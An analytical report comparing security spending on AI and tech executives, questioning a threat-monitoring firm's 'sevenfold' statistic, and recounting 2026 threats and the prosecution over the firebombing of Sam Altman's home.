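| Direct costs, allowance and personal flights | $24,965,863 | $2,842,929 | 8.8 |

Lin gives a total of $25.1 million for Zuckerberg, including flights. This slightly overstates the cost of security and travel because it includes $160,040 for work on company property to make his travel more efficient. The total is about 9.1 times Amodei's $2.75 million, but Amodei's figure doesn't include flights.

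Meta paid 8.2 times as much as Anthropic, but that ratio probably exaggerates the difference in protection. Meta withholds tax from Zuckerberg's allowance, and he must spend the rest on security. At the top federal rate of 37%, about $8.8 million would remain before any state tax. Together with the direct costs, that would buy about $17.3 million of security, or 6.3 times Amodei's bill.

Zuckerberg's allowance was exactly $14 million in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and he can put unspent money towards security costs from other years, so the allowance is not a record of what he spent.

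Meta's direct security costs fell by 19% in 2025, from $10.4 million to $8.5 million, which lowered the total including the allowance from $24.4 million to $22.5 million. Meta says only that costs vary with the measures required, Zuckerberg's travel and other factors.

Meta justifies the programme by citing specific threats, which it says every security assessment since the programme began has identified. It also argues that Zuckerberg is "synonymous with Meta", so people who are angry at the company direct that anger at him. Its board committee adds that the costs are appropriate because he takes a salary of $1 and no bonus or shares. That last reason is unrelated to danger, and it makes the allowance look a little more like pay. The salary comparison that drew attention to Amodei's bill is useless here, since Zuckerberg's security cost about 22.5 million times his salary.

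### Other technology companies

Alphabet spent $8,803,400 on Pichai's personal security in 2025, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). This is more than Meta's direct costs for Zuckerberg, so Meta's total is higher only because it includes the allowance. Pichai's security cost 4.4 times his salary, almost the same multiple as Amodei's.

The chipmaker Nvidia (2026) reported $3,975,533 in security costs for its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the year to 25 January 2026. The sum covers security at home and on personal trips, consultants' fees and drivers. Monitoring services and car expenses added less than $40,000 to that.

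The latest available figures for Apple and Amazon are for 2024 and come from Smith (2025), *Meta spends more guarding Mark Zuckerberg than Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon*. Fortune drafted the article partly with generative AI, and an editor checked it. Apple spent $1.4 million on security for Tim Cook, down from $2.4 million in 2023. Amazon spent $1.1 million on Andy Jassy and $1.6 million on its founder and former chief executive, Jeff Bezos.

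At least one figure in the article appears to be out of date. Smith lists $6.8 million for Pichai under 2024 spending, but that matches his total "other compensation" for 2023. The 2024 total was almost $8.4 million.

Tesla buys protection from a security company owned by its chief executive, Elon Musk. It paid that company $4.8 million in 2025, up from $2.8 million in 2024, according to Sherwood News (2026). Smith gives a conflicting figure of $500,000 for 2024 and does not explain what it covers.

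| Company | Person protected | Period | Security cost | Multiple of Amodei's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2025 | $22,498,301, with allowance | 8.2 |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | 2025 | $8,803,400 | 3.2 |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | 2025 | $4.8 million | 1.7 |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Year to 25 January 2026 | $3,975,533 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 2025 | $2,745,874 | 1.0 |
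| Apple | Tim Cook | 2024 | $1.4 million | 0.5 |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy | 2024 | $1.1 million | 0.4 |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | n/a | No figure found | n/a |
| Palantir | Alex Karp | n/a | No figure found | n/a |

Smith includes Microsoft in the comparison but gives no separate figure for it. The best-known figure for the data-analysis company Palantir is for aircraft. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Karp's flights cost the company $17.2 million in 2025, up from $7.7 million in 2024. That total covers both business and personal trips, so it isn't comparable to Amodei's $97,055 in personal flights or to his security bill.

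The most useful comparison would be with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, but the company appears not to have published what it spends on his security. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, described the two companies as racing to go public when Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 in June. Under the current rules, OpenAI would probably have to disclose Altman's security costs if it sold shares to the public.

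SpaceX, which Musk also runs, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its filings may show what it spends on his protection, but no figure has come to light.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Companies differ in which security costs they count as personal rather than business. Meta's direct costs are for security at Zuckerberg's homes and during his personal travel. Alphabet's figure for Pichai includes security "during all travel", which suggests it counts business trips too. Nvidia says its figure reflects the full cost of the services. If Anthropic left out Amodei's protection at work, as the SEC's rules allow, its figure understates his security costs relative to Pichai's.

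Differences in family coverage also complicate the comparison. Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic say their programmes cover relatives, while Alphabet mentions only Pichai. Anthropic spent slightly more on Dario and Daniela Amodei combined than Nvidia spent on Huang and his family.

Personal flights can add millions of dollars to an executive's reported figure, or nothing. Huang repays Nvidia for the extra cost of his personal trips, so they don't appear in his figure. Meta pays for Zuckerberg's, including some on aircraft he owns. Alphabet's latest filing corrects the previous year's, which had omitted $75,651 of Pichai's personal flights.

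Comparing security costs alone can leave out almost half of what a company pays to protect an executive, because the company may also cover the executive's tax on that security. Meta spent $1,027,700 on security for its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, and another $913,076 to cover the tax he owed on it.

Some security spending never appears in a pay table. Tesla (2026) reports that Musk's "realized" pay for 2025 was zero, by a measure that includes the "other compensation" column, so the $4.8 million for his security company is a payment to a supplier, not part of his pay. Industry experts told Fortune that Tesla's contribution is only a small part of what Musk's security costs. A company's spending can be low because a wealthy founder pays for his own protection, even if he has many guards.

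The pay tables also cover only a handful of top executives. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is not among the five in Alphabet's table. If Alphabet pays for his protection, the public cannot see the cost, even though he may attract more hostility over AI than the company's finance chief, whose pay it must itemise.

Differences in dating cause smaller errors. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its figure for fiscal 2025 mostly covers calendar 2024. Smith dates the company's $3.5 million to 2024, while Benefits and Pensions Monitor dates it to 2025. Anyone who combined the two accounts might conclude that Nvidia spent the same amount in both years.

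Comparison may soon become even harder. Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia report this protection as pay, but state in their filings that they do not consider it a personal benefit. If the SEC adopts the looser definition it proposed in November, they could cite that position to justify leaving the cost out.

### How common such spending is

The pay consultancy Compensation Advisory Partners examined 90 large US public companies whose financial years ended between March and November 2025. It found that 40 of them (44.4%) paid for their chief executive's personal security, up from 34 a year earlier and 27 the year before that (Eastman and Broaddus, 2026, *Prevalence of CEO Personal Security Perquisites Continues to Rise*). None of the 90 dropped the benefit during the period.

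*Early Look* (2026), by Joyce Chen of the pay-data firm Equilar, covers a broader group, the S&P 500. It counts companies that protect any executive in their pay tables, not only the chief executive.

| Year | S&P 500 companies protecting any top executive | Median cost | Sample of 90 protecting the chief executive | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23.6% | $55,228 | n/a | n/a |
| 2022 | 25.4% | $70,266 | n/a | n/a |
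| 2023 | 28.0% | $99,655 | 30.0% | $94,581 |
| 2024 | 33.5% | $108,714 | 37.8% | $65,255 |
| 2025 | 37.8% | $130,468 | 44.4% | $57,221 |

The medians move in opposite directions. The smaller sample's median fell, even though 72% of the companies in it that could be compared with the year before reported higher costs in 2025. The most likely explanation is that companies new to the benefit start with small bills. Suppose three companies spend $60,000, $100,000 and $200,000, for a median of $100,000. If each spends 10% more the next year and two others start at $20,000 and $30,000, the median falls to $66,000.

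A few very large bills pull the average far above the median. In the sample of 90, the average was $289,422 in 2025, and 12.1% of the companies that disclosed a cost (almost certainly four of 33) reported more than $1 million. Amodei's bill was 48 times the sample's median and more than nine times its average.

His personal flights were much less unusual. They cost $97,055, below the sample median of $137,685. Spending on flights seems to depend more on the individual executive than spending on security does. Every company that began paying for personal flights in 2025 cited security, but every company that stopped did so when it changed its chief executive.

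The 90 companies are those whose financial years don't end in December, so they may not represent large companies in general. Chen used only filings made by 7 April 2026, so the investment firm Blackstone has the highest spending in the Equilar analysis, at nearly $13.5 million. Meta didn't file its much larger figure until 16 April. Equilar's later count, reported by Benefits and Pensions Monitor, raised the 2025 share to 39.7% and the median to $136,000.

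### What changed after Brian Thompson's murder

Security spending was already rising when a gunman killed Thompson in Manhattan in December 2024. The share of executives with security benefits at the 500 largest US companies by revenue rose sharply between 2020 and 2024, according to Equilar's *Executive Security Perks*.

The study by Eastman and Broaddus is a cleaner test of the murder's effect because all the financial years it labels 2024 ended before the murder, and all those it labels 2025 include at least some months after it. Seven companies added security for their chief executive in 2024 and six in 2025. Only one company, a competitor of UnitedHealthcare, mentioned the murder in its filing.

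Equilar's published figures give limited support to the view of its research director, Courtney Yu, who sees a larger effect and told Benefits and Pensions Monitor that the prevalence of spending went "much higher" only after the murder. The share of S&P 500 companies with security benefits rose by 5.5 percentage points in 2024, nearly all of it before the murder could have influenced spending, and by 4.3 points in 2025. With the later count for 2025, that year's rise is 6.2 points, only slightly more than in 2024.

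A steady rise doesn't rule out an effect from the murder, since growth might otherwise have slowed. The murder may also have affected the amount companies spent more than the number of companies that spent anything. The clearest case is the Californian power company Edison International, whose security costs rose from $94,276 in 2024 to more than $4.5 million in 2025. It gave three executives more protection after the murder and the wildfires around Los Angeles in January 2025, so the murder was only part of the reason.

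Other changes don't show up in these totals. Some companies took photographs of their leaders off their websites and tightened their travel rules, according to Smith. James Hamilton, a former FBI agent who runs a security firm, told Benefits and Pensions Monitor that executives were now accepting measures they had refused for years. He has a commercial interest in that trend, but his account fits the companies' behaviour.

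The murder therefore probably strengthened an existing trend, but it does not explain the whole rise in spending. Hostility towards AI is not the main reason either, since many of the companies are in other industries. Walmart and the medical device maker Medtronic are among those that recently reported security benefits for the first time.

### Anthropic's comparison with its peers

Lin reports that Anthropic told investors its security measures for senior executives are comparable to those at other high-profile technology companies. The public record supports this for the types of protection provided. Nvidia lists home security, protection on personal trips, drivers and private flights, and Alphabet's list is similar apart from the flights.

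Dario Amodei's security bill is also within the group's range. It was lower than those for the heads of Meta, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia, and higher than the 2024 bills for the heads of Apple and Amazon. Daniela Amodei's bill of $1,293,629 is more unusual for someone who isn't chief executive. It exceeds what Meta spent on security for Olivan, before tax payments, and is more than twice the $581,864 that Alphabet spent on its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler.

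Anthropic was much smaller than these peers in 2025, so its spending looks higher relative to revenue. Amodei's security bill was about 0.05% of Anthropic's annual revenue, if that is taken as four times its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.5 billion. Zuckerberg's was about 0.011% of Meta's revenue, and Huang's was about 0.002% of Nvidia's. But the danger to an executive doesn't rise in proportion to revenue. Yu says spending depends more on how visible and controversial a chief executive is than on company size, and by that standard it is reasonable to compare Amodei with the heads of far larger companies.

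The statement is still weak evidence that the Amodeis needed this level of protection. Anthropic chose the comparison group, and "high-profile" technology companies include the biggest spenders in the country. Yu also says companies consider giving their own executives the benefits that competitors provide, so their programmes may be similar partly because they copy each other.

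## What the sevenfold rise in threats measures

The claim that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold comes from Liferaft, a firm that sells threat monitoring. The figure is reasonable evidence that online hostility towards the AI industry grew quickly in the spring of 2026. It also covers data centers, so it doesn't show how much threats against executives grew. It also doesn't measure how much more danger the executives were in.

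### How the claim changed in the retelling

Liferaft's chief executive, Jonathan Graff, told The Wall Street Journal for a July 2026 article that the speed of the deterioration was surprising. Other outlets then repeated the firm's figure. The Italian news site Il Post was among the first, in *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), and Lin used it in October. The loosest version is in the summary line of Lin's article, which search engines and social networks can show with the link.

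| Version | Kind of threat | Targets | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's article | Digital | AI executives and data centers | Late February to May 2026 |
| Il Post | Not specified | AI executives and data centers | Late February to May 2026 |
| Summary line of Lin's article | Not specified | AI executives | "This year" |

Each omission makes the claim more alarming. Without the word "digital", readers may picture stalkers and break-ins instead of posts. When data centers aren't mentioned, a threat to burn one down looks like a threat to a person. "This year", in an article from 29 October, suggests ten months of growth, although Liferaft's comparison stopped in May.

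### Who did the counting

Liferaft's software searches social networks, forums and the dark web for posts that might concern its clients. Liferaft advertises keyword queries that look for executives' names alongside threatening terms. These queries are a good way to find posts that an analyst should read, but a poor way to count threats, because they could also pick up someone who complains that an AI boss will "kill" their job or someone who condemns an attack. Liferaft may have sorted the posts more carefully for the sevenfold figure, but the press accounts don't explain how it did so.

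Liferaft published a report on threats to AI infrastructure and executives on 31 July, after the figure had appeared in the press. Boguslaw (2026), who covered the report critically, writes that the firm analysed thousands of posts that mentioned "anger at AI executives", "opposition to new data centers" or grievances over the resources they use. None of these is a threat in itself. Boguslaw doesn't say whether the sevenfold figure includes such posts. If it does, it partly measures anger. Neither Boguslaw nor Lin gives the number of threats, the search terms or Liferaft's definition of a threat.

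According to Boguslaw, the report also warns of a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric" because movements organise this way. Evidence that people were planning violence together would be more worrying than any total. But peaceful campaigns also coordinate, and Boguslaw points out that a lawful protest in July at the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would fit the criteria Liferaft and similar firms use to choose what to monitor.

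Liferaft has a commercial interest in the subject. It belongs to Securitas, one of the agencies that employ guards at Anthropic's offices. *When Online Threats Become Real-World Risks* (Graff, 2026) advises security chiefs to argue to their boards that good threat assessment costs little compared with a preventable incident. Competitors make similar offers. Boguslaw reports that in March 2025 the intelligence firm RANE Network offered a US energy regulator an assessment of "anti-technology sector sentiment", and that Kroll markets risk intelligence to data center operators.

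As a monitoring firm, Liferaft has a reason to publicise large increases and to define threats broadly. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and the firm may see patterns that outsiders miss. Graff also acknowledges that false alarms lose a company its employees' trust, and that a security team that treats everything as a crisis eventually stops responding to anything with urgency.

Liferaft's data had already shown a large increase earlier in the year, before the sevenfold one. *Executive Protection in a Noisy World* (2026), a sponsored article in Security Today, used the firm's data to report that calls for violence against chief executives in general had risen nearly fivefold between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The article appeared on 12 March, 19 days before the quarter ended, and doesn't explain how Liferaft allowed for the missing days. It also acknowledges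 that many posts use "CEO" as a symbol for a company, with no particular person in mind.

Multiplying the two increases would be wrong because they concern different targets. But if threats against AI executives also rose during the earlier period, they were already elevated in late February, which would make a further sevenfold rise more striking.

### What a sevenfold rise can hide

A growth rate is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers. Each example in this table uses invented figures to show a sevenfold rise.

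| Invented example | Late February | May | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few threats | 10 | 70 | 7 times |
| Many threats | 1,000 | 7,000 | 7 times |
| Mixed targets, total | 100 | 700 | 7 times |
| – of which against executives | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
| – of which against data centers | 50 | 600 | 12 times |

One analyst could read seventy posts in a day, but 7,000 would need a team. In the mixed example, the headline "threats against AI executives jumped sevenfold" would be false, because those threats only doubled. Threats against executives could also have grown faster than the total.

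The best independent evidence makes the mixed example plausible. The Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies security threats, tracked posts about data centers from July 2025 to July 2026, mainly on X and Reddit. Its *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) describes hundreds of threatening posts, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence. Most of the direct threats were against infrastructure, and only a small minority were against people. However, the researchers searched for discussion of data centers, not AI in general, so they would have missed many threats against executives such as Amodei or Altman.

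The size of the increase also depends on the starting point. Suppose a typical winter week brings 30 threatening posts, but the last week of February happens to bring only 10. A week in May with 70 would be seven times the starting week but only 2.3 times a typical one. Lin doesn't say whether Liferaft compared weeks, months or something else.

Threats can also rise because people post more about AI companies. If 1% of posts about these companies are threatening and the number of posts grows from 1,000 to 7,000, threats grow from 10 to 70 even though the debate has become no more violent. The number of people making threats may also be far smaller than 70, since a single user could write most of them.

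A simple keyword search can both undercount and overcount threats. The Soufan Center found that many hostile users relied on memes, emojis and deliberate misspellings to get past moderators, and a keyword search would miss these too. It would count posts from others who used words like "arson" or "kill" about "a data center" or "everyone involved", without naming a place or a person. If slang changed between February and May, the growth rate would be wrong as well.

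### How news events raise the count

Two attacks in early April fell within Liferaft's period. The first was on the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and the second, four days later, was on Altman's home. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes both.

Attacks like these can prompt many hostile posts from people who have no plans to attack anyone themselves. Some cheer the attacker and others make jokes. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network, found sympathy for the attacker after the Altman incident, including one response that "this should be a nightly occurrence" (GNET, 2026). People who report or condemn an attack also repeat its violent vocabulary, so a careless search would count their posts too.

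Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak (2026) found the same pattern in politics. *Tick tock traitor*, their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), shows that violent posts about US public officials often spiked after major events. Threatening language rose sharply against both Democrats and Republicans after the FBI's search of Mar-a-Lago in 2022 and after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump.

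News unconnected with violence can have a similar effect. In the Soufan Center's data, the volume of posts about data centers surged from April 2026, and each new story spread further than similar stories had earlier in the year. One of the largest waves of posts came in late May, after a video in which Georgia residents blamed construction of a Meta data center for contaminating their water. If Liferaft took its final measurement in late May, it may have done so near the peak of that wave.

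Posts that follow the news can still be dangerous. GNET warns that the Altman attack could inspire copycats. The man accused of it was reportedly inspired by Luigi Mangione, who was charged with killing UnitedHealthcare's Brian Thompson. A surge of approving posts may encourage another attacker even if none of the people who wrote them would commit violence.

### Why posts are a weak guide to violence

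To judge the danger from a rise in threats, a security team would need to know how many people who make threats go on to act and how many attackers made a threat first, and it can't learn either from a count of posts.

Suppose that 1,000 people post threats and two of them are planning an attack. After a shocking news event, 7,000 people post threats, but the same two are the only ones with a plan. The number of people making threats has risen sevenfold while the number of likely attackers hasn't changed. The two would be harder to find, though, because analysts would have seven times as many people to check. (These numbers are also invented. The real proportions for the AI industry are unknown.)

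The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions against treating hostile comments as evidence of planning, but also against dismissing them all as empty talk. It notes that the CTC Sentinel, West Point's journal on terrorism, doesn't predict how often anti-AI violence will occur.

A count of posts can miss a warning. The man accused of attacking Altman's home, who has pleaded not guilty, reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" CEOs in a podcast interview months earlier, according to GNET. If he did, he called for violence, but he did so aloud and against chief executives in general, so a search for written threats against Altman would probably have missed it.

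Danger can even increase as the number of posts falls. *When Online Threats Go Dark, Focus Shifts From Platform to Person* (Cook, 2026) describes an account that obsessively blames an executive. The account shifts from theatrical venting to calm deliberation, moves to a closed forum, and then disappears. Cook, who works for the consultancy S-RM, treats this as a critical moment for analysts, although it would look like an improvement in a monthly total.

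Monitoring is therefore more useful for investigating individual cases than for measuring danger. In a testimonial on Liferaft's website, an electric vehicle manufacturer says its analysts took less than an hour to trace threats from a deleted account to one of its own employees. That would have been just as useful if the total number of threats had been falling.

Threats do harm even when no violence follows. The treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, where a developer was building a disputed data center, resigned in May 2026, citing death threats. The sevenfold figure covers threats against AI executives and data centers, so it may leave out threats against local officials like her. The Soufan Center (2026) found some of the most threatening language in disputes over local planning decisions.

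### Other counts of threats and attacks

No other public count covers the same targets and months as Liferaft's. The alternatives measure different things, but several support the view that threats were already rising before 2026.

Allied Universal, another supplier of guards, surveyed 620 chief security officers for a September 2025 report. Some 66% of technology companies said threats of violence against their executives had increased, compared with an average of 46% across all US companies, according to Fortune (2025). The survey is more relevant to Amodei's 2025 security bill than the sevenfold figure, because it covers technology executives and comes from the same year. But it shows only what share of companies reported an increase, so a company that went from two threats to three counts the same as one that went from two to 200.

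The Soufan Center (2025) wrote in November that online threats to sabotage data centers had proliferated over the previous year. So threats against data centers, which are one part of Liferaft's figure, were already rising when its period began.

Less information is available from police. A December report from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, which serves law enforcement around Philadelphia, warned that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. The report also said that the center lacked specific information about any plans, according to Gizmodo. Il Post reports that San Francisco police responded several times to threats against employees of AI companies, but it gives no total. No police count for the industry is publicly known.

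Congress has much better records of threats. ISD cites 14,938 cases in 2025 involving members of Congress, their families, their staff or the Capitol complex. A similar count for AI companies would be far more informative than a growth rate for posts, because an investigator would at least have looked at each case.

ISD's study of public officials is a useful model for counting posts. The researchers analysed about 800,000 posts, a 5% sample of the available data, and named the main platforms they came from. Violent rhetoric was 241% higher in the year to September 2025 than in the year to September 2022, or about 3.4 times as much. Liferaft's figure implies much faster growth, but differences in method may explain part of the gap. Because ISD compared whole years, a single week of dramatic news would affect its result far less than it would affect a comparison of two short periods.

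Counts of real incidents are smaller still. The Security Executive Council, which researches corporate security, recorded 95 incidents against executives in all industries in the first ten months of 2025, a sharp increase on the year before, according to ASIS International. Most were physical, a category that includes stalking and protests as well as assaults. SecurityInfoWatch's *Executive Targeting Reaches Record Levels as Threats Expand Beyond CEOs* reports that one-third of all incidents led to injury or death. That share is very high, so the data probably favours incidents serious enough to attract attention. The Council's figures show that the danger to executives was growing in 2025, but they don't isolate the AI industry.

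### The months after May

The Council also found that nonviolent incidents were most common from January to May, while violent ones peaked in December and over the summer. If online threats follow the nonviolent pattern, a count that ends in May is a poor basis for a claim about the whole year.

Evidence for the later months is scarce. In the Soufan Center's data, which runs into July 2026, discussion of data centers stayed above its earlier level after the April surge, but threatening posts came in bursts and then died away. Boguslaw describes Liferaft's July report as tracking the "ebb and flow" of hostility over several months, which suggests that the firm also saw falls as well as rises.

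Graff predicted in September that online rhetoric would continue to escalate, but when Lin wrote about Amodei's security at the end of October, the most recent Liferaft figure in the article was still the one for the period ending in May.

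## The threats and attacks of 2026 and the dispute over their causes

The most serious known attack on an AI executive in 2026 took place on 10 April, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempting to murder Altman, and he has pleaded not guilty. The other incidents made public that spring and summer were mostly less serious or less clear, and several led to no arrest.

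| Date in 2026 | Incident | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman | Reported; no suspect named |
| 10 April | Firebomb at Altman's home, then a threat at OpenAI's headquarters | Charged; not guilty plea |
| 12 April | Gunfire near Altman's home | Two arrests; target unclear |
| 15 April | Man in Anthropic's lobby speaks of an executive being killed | Reported; no arrest |
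| April | Job applicant threatens the children of Anthropic employees | Classified by police as a terroristic threat; no arrest |
| June | Customer seeking a refund from Anthropic mentions a pistol | Reported only |

Much of the public information about the Anthropic incidents comes from one Wall Street Journal article published in July. San Francisco police have answered other calls about threats to AI companies' employees. The table therefore lists the incidents that reporters learned of and is a poor guide to the total number.

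### The attack on Altman's home

The fullest public account of the attack is *Criminal Complaint*, which the FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore three days later to obtain an arrest warrant. Such an affidavit contains only enough evidence to justify an arrest, and the defence has no part in writing it.

According to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to California and threw the lit device at Altman's property before dawn. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran away. Nobody was hurt. Officials did not say whether Altman was at home, according to WTOP (2026).

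About 80 minutes later, Moreno-Gama allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and tried to break the glass doors. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices, fuel and a document. Cameras recorded a man at each place, and Villalobos writes that the two appeared to be the same person.

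The document had three parts. In the first, the author apparently admitted trying to kill Altman, encouraged others to commit similar crimes, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second was about the danger that AI would drive humanity to extinction. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a version to people at his former college on the day of the attack.

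The complaint does not identify the people on the list, so it is unclear whether Dario Amodei was among them. But such a list gives other AI companies a reason to review their executives' protection, even without a direct threat.

### The state and federal cases

Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions over the same events. Only the state case includes attempted murder charges, although some news reports conflate the two cases.

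| Case | Main charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| State, over Altman's home | Two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson, possession of an incendiary device | 19 years to life for the state charges |
| State, over OpenAI's headquarters | Attempted arson of an occupied building, attempted criminal threats, possession of a flammable substance | Included above |
| Federal | Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
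| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at his home. The "firearm" in the federal case is the incendiary device, because the broad federal definition of the word includes such devices.

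Prosecutors and defence lawyers disagree about how serious the crime was. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life", according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Diamond Ward, the public defender, called it "a property crime at best" and said prosecutors had overcharged the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

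To prove attempted murder, prosecutors must show that Moreno-Gama intended to kill. The physical damage is weak evidence of intent, since the fire burned a gate and nobody was injured. The document is much stronger evidence, if he wrote it and meant it. He also allegedly threatened, in front of witnesses, to kill people at the headquarters, though that threat did not concern Altman or the guard at his home.

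The other main dispute is over his state of mind. His parents and his lawyer have attributed his actions to his mental health, according to SFist (2026). Ward described a history of autism and mental illness and later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. Jenkins said in the spring that there was no evidence of mental health problems, and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be".

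At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard evidence against the first part of Jenkins's view. The evidence was a diagnosis that could qualify Moreno-Gama for mental health diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Diversion lets a California judge pause a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment, and dismiss the charges if the treatment succeeds. The diagnosis doesn't settle whether he intended to kill, because a person can be severely ill and still plan an attack. His lawyers were seeking diversion in June, but Ward said after the July hearing that they were not pursuing it for now.

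Federal prosecutors raised the possibility of terrorism but did not charge it in the complaint. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Craig Missakian, the US attorney for San Francisco, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. An attack on a company's chief executive might not meet that condition, because the attacker could be trying to punish him or stop the company's work without demanding anything of the government.

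Police also investigated whether Moreno-Gama had help. A young woman had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him, and officers were trying to identify her, according to records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle and described in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative could have made it without knowing his plans. Two days after the attack, hotel staff found a gun in a room registered to him. The federal complaint mentions neither the gun nor an accomplice.

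The state and federal cases have moved through the courts separately:

- **13 April:** Federal prosecutors filed their complaint, and FBI agents spent several hours at his home near Houston.
- **14 April:** He appeared in state court for the first time, and the judge postponed his arraignment at his lawyers' request.
- **1 May:** He appeared in federal court, where the judge ordered him detained and scheduled a preliminary hearing for 12 May.
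- **5 May:** His lawyer entered pleas of not guilty to the state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday (2026).
- **8 July:** The state judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, after the defence asked for more time.

A preliminary hearing decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No account of the August hearing has been found, nor any record of a plea to the federal charges. On 29 October, Lin still described Moreno-Gama as a defendant who had pleaded not guilty, so the case had probably not ended by then.

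### The gunfire two days later

On Sunday 12 April, someone fired a gun near Altman's home, and police arrested a man and a woman in their twenties. The Week's *AI* presents the shooting as part of a violent backlash against AI, but Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, notes that it was unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman.

Neither article mentions a motive or charges against the two suspects. Both appeared in April, within weeks of the arrests, and Lin's later account of threats against AI executives omits the shooting. The timing and place are suspicious, but the shooting could have been unrelated to Altman, so without more evidence it should not count as a second attack on him.

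### The incidents at Anthropic

The man who entered Anthropic's San Francisco office on 15 April may have been making a threat or passing on a warning. Lin reports that he followed an employee into the lobby and told a security guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". Il Post, which relies on the same Wall Street Journal article, adds that he handed over an envelope addressed to an executive and said he wanted to warn the executive. The encounter ended without force or an arrest.

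A stranger who says others will carry out a killing might be delusional, have real information, or be disguising his own threat. A security team has to treat all three as urgent, particularly five days after an attack on a competitor's chief executive. But only the last is a threat, and the press accounts don't show which it was or name the executive.

Another case involved a job applicant who had given Anthropic a false identity. He allegedly wrote online that he would harm the children of its employees. He described this as punishment for the company, which he said had stolen his work. Police classified the posts as a terroristic threat but made no arrest.

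California's offence of criminal threats, which people often still call "terrorist threats", covers serious threats to kill or badly injure someone, whatever the motive. The police classification therefore does not imply a political motive or a link to terrorism. It is also only an initial label for a report and carries much less weight than a criminal charge.

According to Lin, the June message came from a customer who wanted a refund and talked about bringing a pistol to the company's office. Lin does not mention an arrest or any police classification of the message. The customer may have wanted only to frighten the company into paying. In August, a Claude user allegedly threatened Amodei in a chat, the only publicised threat of the year known to have named him.

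### Incidents since September

Little public information is available about the autumn. A case reported in November involves alleged spying but no threat of violence. A former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met and is due to stand trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Companies may still treat threats to employees and attempts to steal confidential information together. Anthropic mentions both in the same sentence of its S-1 and connects them to growing public attention on AI. Someone who can get into an executive's meeting room unnoticed is a concern for both physical and information security. But the bugging case is not evidence that executives were in greater physical danger in the autumn.

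### Threats before 2026

Every incident in the table happened after the period covered by Amodei's $2.75 million security bill, so none of them can explain it.

The only earlier publicly known threat against an AI company came in November 2025, when, according to Nolan, OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff at its San Francisco offices. That threat could have affected Anthropic's spending only in the last weeks of the year. Anthropic's board decided during 2025 that the Amodeis needed more protection, but the month is not public, so it is not certain that the decision came before the threat.

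The evidence from 2024 is weaker. According to Boguslaw, Anthropic security staff said in a 2025 podcast interview that they had steered an executive away from a protest the year before. This suggests Anthropic was already attending to its executives' safety on trips, but a protest is not a threat, and this one may not have been about AI.

The remaining explanations are the two the board gave, the security studies and growing media attention, and the general alarm among corporate boards after the murder of UnitedHealthcare's Brian Thompson. Threats that Anthropic kept private could also have contributed, but no specific threat against Amodei from 2024 or 2025 is publicly known.

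### Who blames whom

The attack on Altman's home started an argument over its cause. The argument soon broadened to why so many people dislike AI, which is a different question because what makes many people dislike AI is not necessarily what drives a few to violence.

Some people online blamed "AI doomers", a disparaging name for those who believe AI could destroy humanity. Their case rests on the document found with Moreno-Gama, which warned of human extinction. A person convinced that a few companies are about to kill everyone can see attacking the people who run them as self-defence. On this view, activists who describe the danger in such terms share responsibility even if they never mention violence.

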